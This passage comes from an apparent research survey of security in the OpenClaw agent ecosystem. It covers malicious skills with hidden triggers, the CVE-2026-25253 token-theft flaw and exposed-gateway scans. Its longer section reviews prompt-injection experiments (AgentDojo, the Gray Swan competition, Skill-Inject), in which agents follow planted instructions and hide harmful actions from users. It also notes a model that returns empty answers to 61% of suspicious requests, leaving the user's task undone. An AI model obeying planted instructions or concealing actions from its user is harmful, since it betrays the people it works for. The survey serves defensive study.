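Most surveys cover only the skills online when they begin. *Agent Skills in the Wild* left out 7,353 skills, 17.3% of its first collection, because their repositories had disappeared. Some developers had no doubt just deleted old projects, but malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear, so the omission probably lowers the share it found to be malicious. Antiy CERT avoided this problem by searching ClawHub's history, which is one reason its count is so high. None of the surveys covers skills that companies keep in private repositories or that people share directly.

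Some malicious skills act only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues found two that stay inactive until they receive a particular codeword, and another that downloads its harmful part only on what looks like a real company server outside working hours. They recognised these from the text and code. A skill with a better-hidden condition would have shown no harmful behaviour during its 60-second test and been recorded as unconfirmed. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), the company's latest work on a set of 35,878 submitted skills, describes how publishers also hide instructions from human readers.

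The largest gap in this evidence is between finding a malicious skill and showing that it harmed someone. The 60 ClawHavoc packages still online on 5 February had 14,285 downloads in total, but a downloaded package did nothing until the user or their agent also installed the fake helper program. The keys that left the container in Liu and colleagues' laboratory test were fake, so no one could lose anything. The number of malicious skills is also a poor estimate of the number of victims because use is uneven. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, so one malicious skill in that group could reach more people than hundreds of unused ones.

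## Audits and internet scans of deployed agents

An attacker who reaches an agent's control interface does not need a user to install a malicious skill or the model to follow a planted instruction. OpenClaw's gateway accepts commands from anyone with its token or password and treats them as the owner's. An attacker with either one can read every session, change settings, turn off protections and run commands on paired devices. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not prevent this, because the commands come through the owner's channel.

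Researchers studying this risk have reviewed OpenClaw's code and found hundreds of specific flaws. They have also scanned the internet for installations that strangers can reach, and these scans have produced larger and more alarming numbers that are much harder to interpret.

### CVE-2026-25253

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw's control interface is CVE-2026-25253 (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws). Owners can control the gateway through a web page, and in older versions a link could set which gateway that page connected to. The page connected without checking the address or asking the user, and sent the stored token as part of the connection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that anyone who opened a malicious link could give their token to an attacker. The attacker could then loosen the sandbox and tool rules and run commands on the owner's machine.

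Keeping the gateway off the internet did not help, because the owner's browser runs on the same computer and made the outgoing connection itself.

GitLab lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10, or "high", on the standard CVSS scale. An attacker needed no account and little skill to gain complete control, but the user had to open something. Without that requirement, the score would have been 9.8, or "critical". GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, includes a 3 February assessment by the American agency CISA. CISA knew of a working demonstration but recorded no real attacks. It judged that attackers could not automate the whole process, which means they would have had to lure each owner separately.

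Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, and all earlier versions were vulnerable. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the public disclosure to 3 February, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 1 February. The fix was already available on both dates, though owners still had to install it.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the agent's own tools. They also accepted a gateway address without checking it, so a manipulated model could give away the token with no click from the owner. Another flaw let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands. Each part of the program relied on another to check the request. The maintainers now limit the tools to the local gateway and any remote one the owner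 has configured, and they have blocked that way of changing the approved list.

OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, had a simpler flaw. According to the project's January 2026 advisory, OpenCode automatically started a local server that required no login. Any program on the computer, or a website open in the user's browser, could use the server to run commands as the user. Version 1.0.216 fixed this. Both agents had treated connections from the user's computer as coming from the user.

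### Counting exposed installations

Some owners put the gateway directly on the public internet to reach it remotely, although the project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched control page titles for the two names the software had before OpenClaw, so it would have missed any copy with a different title. It also couldn't count gateways behind tunnelling services such as Cloudflare's.

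Other counts soon followed. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted every installation that the security company Bitsight saw over nearly two weeks. SecurityScorecard kept a running total that rose while journalists were writing about it, which probably explains why Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* give such different figures for its research. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, used Censys data from the end of March. The highest figure is in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which relays a public list whose method is unclear.

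| Who counted | Date | Installations | What the count covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two older titles |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 | Everything seen during the period |
| SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | 40,214 | Installations on 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, higher count | Early 2026 | More than 135,000 | A running total |
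| Censys, cited by CyberDesserts | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 | Machines that answered a probe that day |
| Public watchboard | Undated | 605,904 | Installations listed as reachable and active |

These figures don't form a trend, because a two-week count includes machines that were online for only an hour and a one-day count leaves them out. One address can also host several installations, and SecurityScorecard's earlier figures average 1.4 per address.

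CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell sharply after a peak in February. Censys's March figure is less than half of SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but almost three times Censys's own January figure. Exposure may well have peaked between January and March, but comparing results from two companies' methods can't establish that.

The watchboard's figures are even harder to reconcile with the other sources. They put 57% of installations in China and 25% in the United States, whereas Censys had found more in the United States. Either the watchboard measures something different or use in China grew greatly after January. The page also promotes a commercial service for running agents securely.

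### Reachable and exploitable

Loading an agent's control page shows only that the machine is reachable from the internet. To take over the agent, an attacker must still get past the login, exploit a flaw that doesn't require logging in, or trick the owner. Most of the installations Censys found required a token. Censys doesn't give a number for the rest, and there seems to be no reliable public count of gateways that let strangers in without any login. That count would be the most useful number to have, but it is hard to collect because testing a stranger's login can be illegal. Scanners often infer weaknesses from the software version instead.

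SecurityScorecard estimated how many installations were vulnerable, but the reported figures differ. Its report *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* links 35.4% to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Techzine reports 12,812 installations with the same risk. The two figures would match if the total was about 36,200, which the running count must have passed before reaching 40,214. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable, which may include less serious flaws.

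Techzine names CVE-2026-25253 among the flaws behind the warning. Outdated installations have this flaw, but an attacker who finds one can't exploit it unless the owner opens a link. A laptop running the same version is equally vulnerable even if it never appears in a scan. None of the scans measured the number of outdated installations, which matters much more for this flaw than the number of exposed ones.

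SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine presents this as a sign that attackers are already active, but the evidence is weak because a cloud server's address may have previously belonged to another customer, or the breach may have come through other software. CyberDesserts reports that most of the machines in the March count also accepted remote logins and about half ran web servers.

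Someone is looking for these agents. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a decoy computer that logged 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI names, including Claude and OpenAI, between 10 March and 13 April 2026. That is only one or two a day, and some had nothing to do with OpenClaw. A gateway with no login might soon be noticed, but requests like these don't show that anyone broke in.

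SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the installations were heavily concentrated at large hosting providers, which suggests that many people copied the same insecure set-up. Censys found at least 30% on Alibaba's cloud, though it warns that its view of the internet may have inflated this share. If a few set-up guides or ready-made images are responsible, correcting them would protect more people than warning owners one by one.

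### Moltbook's exposed database

Agents also depend on websites that their owners don't control. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post and reply to each other, opened in late January 2026, and many of its bots ran on OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers worried attackers could use the site to practise hijacking agents before moving on to more important targets. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the agents' conversations were mostly performative and partly faked, but that the site was still a live demonstration of the dangers researchers had warned about.

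Moltbook's most serious known failure was an ordinary database misconfiguration. In early February, the security company Wiz reported that it had let outsiders read and change almost everything on the site, including about 1.5 million tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 e-mail addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed the misconfiguration within hours of the report.

A stolen Moltbook token let its holder post as someone else's agent but did not give access to the owner's computer. The ability to edit posts was probably more dangerous, because an attacker could have added instructions to a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, so the number of tokens greatly overstates the number of people at risk.

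### Where OpenClaw's flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the software they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Typical fault |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Leaked tokens and missing permission checks |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% | Sender identified by a name that anyone can change |
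| Command approval | 77 | 16.4% | Decision based on a command's wording, not its effect |
| Tools | 69 | 14.7% | Unchecked file paths and network addresses |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% | Unsafe settings passed on without a check |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Outside content trusted without verification |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% | Outside data placed where it could pass for instructions |
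| Other | 6 | 1.3% | Various |

The gateway also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The maintainers don't count prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability, so few reports of it become advisories. The small share of advisories about text the model reads therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare.

Thirteen of the advisories describe the same mistake, which the developers of the affected messaging channels each made separately. An owner could list the people allowed to message the agent, but these channels accepted a display name or username as proof of identity, so a stranger could get in by adopting an approved person's name. OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram treated matching by username as a feature. The fix was to accept only the permanent account number that the chat service assigns. The maintainers also wrote a tool to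 convert old Telegram lists, since many owners would otherwise have locked out their own contacts.

OpenClaw approved commands by comparing their text with a list of permitted ones, but the same text can have different effects depending on how the system interprets it. The maintainers patched three separate ways around the check between 22 and 24 February. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that all three came from the same wrong assumption, and that patching them one at a time leaves room for more bypasses. Advisories in this group grew from 46 in February to 77 in April, which supports their argument.

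### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, the maintainers published *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*, which gives the results of a much more systematic review by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of that post, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues in version 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) and in the long-term version 2026.7.33.

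In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's models search code for flaws, and Trail of Bits engineers decide which findings are real and help write patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers need to check the findings because the models also produce many plausible false alarms, which volunteer maintainers don't have time to sort through. OpenAI helps fund OpenClaw's foundation and employs Steinberger, so it had ties to both sides of the audit. Those ties are no reason to doubt the 24 findings, but the absence of critical ones would have been more convincing from an unconnected auditor.

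Most of the recurring faults concerned permissions. When an agent handled a request in several steps, the requester's restrictions did not always carry over to the later steps. For example, a colleague might be allowed to ask the agent about the calendar but not to run commands. If the agent passes the colleague's request to a second agent without that restriction, the second agent may act with the owner's full rights.

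OpenClaw also sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another. In other cases, it checked one resource or action and then used a different one. This can happen when something replaces a file after a program approves it but before the program opens it.

During long-running tasks, an agent could also keep using access after the owner had revoked it. If a program checks permission only at the start of a task, later changes have no effect until the task ends, and OpenClaw's runs can last up to 48 hours by default. The remedy is to check again before each action. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) describes a similar fault from July, though nothing connects it to the audit. After an owner replaced the secret that protects incoming messages from Slack or Zalo, OpenClaw could still accept the old one for a while. An owner who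 replaced a stolen secret would have wrongly believed the problem was solved.

These faults matter little when one person owns the gateway and is its only user, because no other user has restricted permissions to bypass. They become serious when people share an agent, and OpenClaw 2.0, which contained many of the repairs, also added shared sessions. If teams use shared sessions to separate colleagues with different rights, which the maintainers don't support, they will depend on the checks that the auditors found unreliable.

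### More flaws or closer inspection

The total number of reported flaws in OpenClaw kept rising through mid-April, but the rate fell after February. Suwansathit and colleagues' figures work out at about 4 advisories a day until 16 February, 12 or 13 a day for the rest of that month, and 5 a day from March to mid-April. Code quality is unlikely to have collapsed and recovered within a few weeks, so most of the spike probably came from a sudden increase in researchers examining the software.

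Steinberger makes a similar case in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. GitHub listed 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They had rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Steinberger explains that finding a flaw in such a famous project is a "career trophy", and that many reports only describe intended behaviour, such as the agent running commands. However, the maintainers also wrote the rules that decide what is invalid, so some of the closed reports may describe attacks that work but fall outside those rules.

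Companies that use AI to search for software flaws have a commercial interest in saying that agent software has not been examined enough. AISLE, which calls itself the leading source of OpenClaw vulnerability disclosures, argues that people have come to trust agent software much faster than anyone has examined it. Its system had previously found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that experts have studied for years, which suggests that such tools would find flaws in almost any large program.

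Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet programme is a better comparison. It has reported 2,055 issues in 72 open-source codebases, or about 29 each, so OpenClaw's 24 looks unremarkable. The comparison is rough, because the projects differ in size and an issue is not always a security flaw. One maintainer reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had been audited the year before. Finding flaws is also now faster than fixing them, since 67% of the issues the programme reported still had no patch, a larger share than for OpenClaw.

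Closer inspection therefore explains most of the count, but the software still had design flaws. Each channel's developer had to decide how to identify a sender, which a careful design would have settled once. The sandbox had a similar gap, since it originally passed on container settings without checking whether they weakened the isolation. These flaws suggest that the program grew faster than its security design.

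The audit result is moderately encouraging because it came after months of repairs and included nothing critical. But it covers only particular versions of a program that changes every week. CertiK, a security firm whose review of OpenClaw stops at 18 March 2026, cautions that such agent systems evolve extremely fast. A fair measure of progress would come from repeating the same search, with the same effort, on each new release, and nobody has published one.

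### How authorities responded

China took the strongest action. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Such a restriction protects an office even from undiscovered flaws, and it doesn't depend on employees to configure anything correctly. But the office also loses the tool, and employees may move the same work to personal machines that their employer can't monitor.

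Official action in Europe and the United States was narrower. Belgium's cybersecurity agency warned about OpenClaw in early 2026. CISA's assessment of CVE-2026-25253 helps organisations decide how urgently to install the update, but it covers only that flaw. An organisation that installed the update promptly would have blocked the malicious-link attack but could still have had a gateway on the public internet with no login.

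## Controlled experiments on prompt injection

Most of the evidence on how often agents obey planted instructions comes from experiments in which researchers plant the instructions themselves and count how often the agents obey. Vulnerability counts and incident reports, such as those on the Cline case, are of little use for estimating this rate.

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to more than 80%. Part of this spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from where the researchers put the injected instruction, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as a success.

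### How an experiment works

An injection experiment starts with a user task, such as summarising the day's appointments. The researchers add an instruction with a different goal, such as sending private files to a stranger, and put it where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the description of a calendar event. The agent then uses its tools to work on the user's task. In a simulated environment, the tools act on invented data inside a test program, such as a made-up mailbox or bank account. In a real environment, they act on working accounts that the researchers set up for the test.

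Afterwards, the researchers check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A program can do this by comparing the environment before and after, for instance to see whether money moved or a message went out. Other goals, such as misleading the user, require judgement, which researchers often leave to a second language model. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rejected this method in *AgentDojo* because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the second model.

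The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and task success is the share in which it completes the user's task. Researchers need both because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. The security vendor Reco found a less extreme case when it compared two Claude models with nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with a suspicious request and declined it. Fable 5 returned an empty answer 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty answer is safe, but it leaves the user's task undone and doesn't warn them that someone has tampered with their data.

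A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resists prompt injection.

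### AgentDojo

AgentDojo dates from 2024, and researchers still use it. Earlier tests such as InjecAgent handed the model a single piece of hostile text. In AgentDojo the agent has to choose its own tools, and some tasks take up to 18 tool calls. There are four simulated environments, and the test cases combine every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
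|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workplace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. None completed more than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Under attack, most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points. A single generic attack succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a detector for planted instructions cut the success rate to 8%. The attack rarely worked when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as e-mailing somebody a login code.

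The more capable models were easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't find this very surprising, because weak models often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. By 2026 the pattern had disappeared, at least among leading models, which can all do what a typical attacker wants.

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, but its tasks are still fairly short and tidy. Real agents also encounter outside instructions that they should follow, such as the set-up steps in a software project. A defence that ignores all outside instructions may therefore do better in tests than in real use. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safety filter, includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life.

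### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In public competitions, hundreds of outsiders write the attacks instead of the researchers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

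Each of the 41 scenarios began with a fixed conversation between a user and an agent. Participants could insert text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an e-mail or a comment in code, and they knew which action they had to cause. The agent then took one turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios a program checked for the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final answer hid the action from the user.

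Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as mail or shopping services, at a rate of 4.8%. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for programming agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the programming scenarios, which they took from real sessions, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

The headline rates depend heavily on which attempts and outcomes are counted. Participants could read the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. The paper divides successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those failed the concealment check on its final answer. The same calculation gives roughly 2% for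 Opus 4.5 instead of 0.5%. The harmful-action rates are more relevant for an agent that works unattended overnight, because the damage happens before anyone reads its answer.

Attacks can succeed in many scenarios even when only a small percentage of attempts work. In the final results, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models did well. That calls for some caution, but the design limits the scope for bias. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160).

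An earlier Gray Swan competition covered several kinds of rule-breaking in 44 scenarios. According to Towards AI, average success rates ranged from 7.0% to 17.1%, depending on the kind of rule, and participants compromised nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts. The newer competition's lower rates aren't proof that models improved, because its scenarios were different and its concealment rule made success harder.

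### Agents that browse, and OpenClaw itself

Browser agents see web pages as screenshots and act with a mouse and keyboard. Eight scenarios in the 2026 competition tested them on booking systems, moderation dashboards and similar pages, with the attack text planted in places such as advertisements and sidebars. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time, almost double the rate when it used ordinary tools. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in the browser, at 1.1% compared with 0.6% with tools. Every other model tested in both settings was less vulnerable in the browser.

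Anthropic's tests of a later model, Opus 4.6, show a much larger gap. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card, attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model had extended thinking on in the graphical test, so the interface may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, an owner who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a browser.

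Most of these experiments leave out the agent framework, including protections such as the labels OpenClaw puts around outside text. *LivePI* (2026) therefore uses a working OpenClaw installation on a rented server. The agent can run commands, browse the web and chat on Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp, and it has live credentials for a mail account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The server's firewall has a common setup that blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from sending data to outsiders. Results from a live installation are more convincing than those from a simulation, but they become outdated faster, and *LivePI* tested a version from March.

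An agent with a memory can save a planted instruction one day and act on it later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) measures these two steps separately for OpenClaw. If an agent saved planted text half the time and acted on saved text half the time, the attack would succeed 25% of the time overall, but the risk would be 50% once the text was saved. To measure the second step alone, the researchers put the text in the agent's files before the session began. An installed skill also bypasses the first step, because its text is already in the agent's files.

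A framework's security can also depend on the model its owner connects to it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compares OpenClaw running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Kimi K2.5 had the higher attack success rate in more categories than GPT-5.4 mini did. In the defence-evasion category, for example, 6 of 28 attacks on OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 succeeded. An attack success rate for OpenClaw is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

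### Instructions hidden in skills

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of planting an instruction inside a skill. This is harder for the model to handle than a hostile e-mail, because a skill consists of instructions and the model has to work out which ones are bad.

The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 test cases, each of which pairs a planted instruction with a user task. In 76 cases the instruction is obviously harmful, such as one to destroy the user's files. In the other 126 it is harmful only in some circumstances. For example, sending a copy of every document to an outside server could be a backup or a theft. The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent.

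Without further guidance, the agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the instructions whose harm depends on circumstances. The paper's abstract reports attack success rates of "up to 80%", which seems to refer to this result. But Schmotz and colleagues call these cases ambiguous, because nothing told the agent that the action was forbidden. The obviously harmful instructions are a fairer test. In a single run, Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 15.9%, Sonnet 4.5 46.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%.

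The researchers also gave the agents a written policy. Averaged over three models, a policy prohibiting the action reduced the rate at which agents carried out the ambiguous instructions from 46.8% to 26.1%. A policy expressly allowing the action should have raised the rate, but the rate was only 43.1%. The models therefore carried out about a quarter of the prohibited instructions and failed to carry out more than half of the permitted ones, a failure that measuring only attack success would have missed.

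The warning lost most of its benefit when the attacker could also change the skill's short description, which the agent reads before starting any task, and the rate rose back to 43.7%. Moving the harmful action into a script also helped the attacker, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The paper's text puts the average gain from scripts at over 30 percentage points, which doesn't match these figures. The results also mention 82 obvious and 139 ambiguous cases, both more than the benchmark's listed totals. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but they are a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

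By contrast, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* found that GPT-5.4 mini resisted every attack in the category that covers add-ons, and attributed this to a relatively complete protection mechanism. That gives OpenClaw too much credit, because the result comes from one model and one set of attacks. Skill-Inject's results for other OpenAI models suggest that a different set of attacks could easily produce a different result.

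### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is a weak test of a defence, because a developer can easily build something that stops only those attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues argued this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite later research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a design that keeps untrusted text away from the agent with the tools, and the design stopped all but 2 of 649 attacks. The researchers chose those attacks because they worked on the ordinary version of OpenClaw, so the test doesn't show how the design would do against attacks written to defeat it.

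AI companies now run adaptive attacks automatically. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, and OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. Anthropic has Gray Swan test its models with a tool that can make up to 200 attempts at each coding scenario. Google writes in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it does not expect any single defence to solve prompt injection entirely.

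Adaptive tests are better evidence than fixed lists of attacks, but their results are harder to compare because the attacker changes as well as the model. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in February. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card for Fable 5, quotes 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. Opus might have become worse at resisting injection between those versions, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the rise equally well.

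According to *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the company, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of 19 scenarios before Anthropic published the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models generally resist prompt injection better than older ones from the same company when researchers run the same test on both. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on all 13 competition models and two others. Of these attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against it and none against Gemini 3 Pro. However, the difference is large enough that at least part of it probably reflects better resistance in the newer model.

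Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, had the best result to date on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark when it came out in June 2026. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found, based partly on a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

In OpenAI's results from August, the failure rate depends mostly on where the instruction comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. For instructions hidden in e-mails, web pages, files or tool results, the average rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Hidden instructions are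 the relevant ones for hijacking, because an agent's owner rarely wants to attack it.

All three companies have since released newer models. The card for Fable 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* reports that Gemini 4 Argon, available since October, adds real-time screening. The rates for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Pro don't carry over to these successors, because a new release can change both the model and its safeguards.

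The improvement seems to depend more on the company and its training methods than on greater capability. Across the competition's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test, and with so few models it could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

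A model's rank also depends on the test. In the competition, Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the three Claude models and Haiku 4.5 the least. When tested with obviously harmful skills, Haiku 4.5 did best and Sonnet 4.5 did far worse than the other two. A good score on hostile e-mails could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for an agent that installs skills.

Open-weight models were generally less resistant. Participants successfully attacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where it was tested, and 53% of the collected attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Even SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions in data, was among the less resistant models. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But people who run an open-weight model on their own computer have to provide any extra safeguards themselves, whereas a commercial provider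 can add them to its service.

Testing a strong model with old attacks that succeeded against weaker ones will make it look almost immune. Of the collected attacks, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

### The effect of repetition

An attacker can usually try more than once, since sending a hundred e-mails takes little more effort than sending one. If each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1-p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1-(1-p)^k. With p at 1%, this is about 63% after 100 tries.

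| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 200 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A published rate also needs a clear unit. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, the formula gives about a 56% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts will succeed. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer.

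Attempts at an attack are often not independent, because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 10% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance per attempt.

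In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, independent attempts would be expected to succeed in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in 35%. Uneven effort explains some of the difference, since participants could spend as long as they liked on any scenario.

Skill-Inject has similar results. Schmotz and colleagues placed each obviously harmful instruction at five positions in a skill and counted the instruction as successful if it worked at any of them. The last column shows what five independent tries would have produced.

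| Model | One run | Any of five positions | If independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 35.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 99.7% |

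The comparison is rough because the five-position test used fewer instructions and a different judge. But every model's result is well below the prediction, and the extra tries make no difference for Haiku 4.5. It seems to refuse certain instructions wherever they appear and to follow others almost as consistently.

The results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface are less reassuring. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 99% after 24. The actual rate was lower, but a persistent attacker still usually succeeded.

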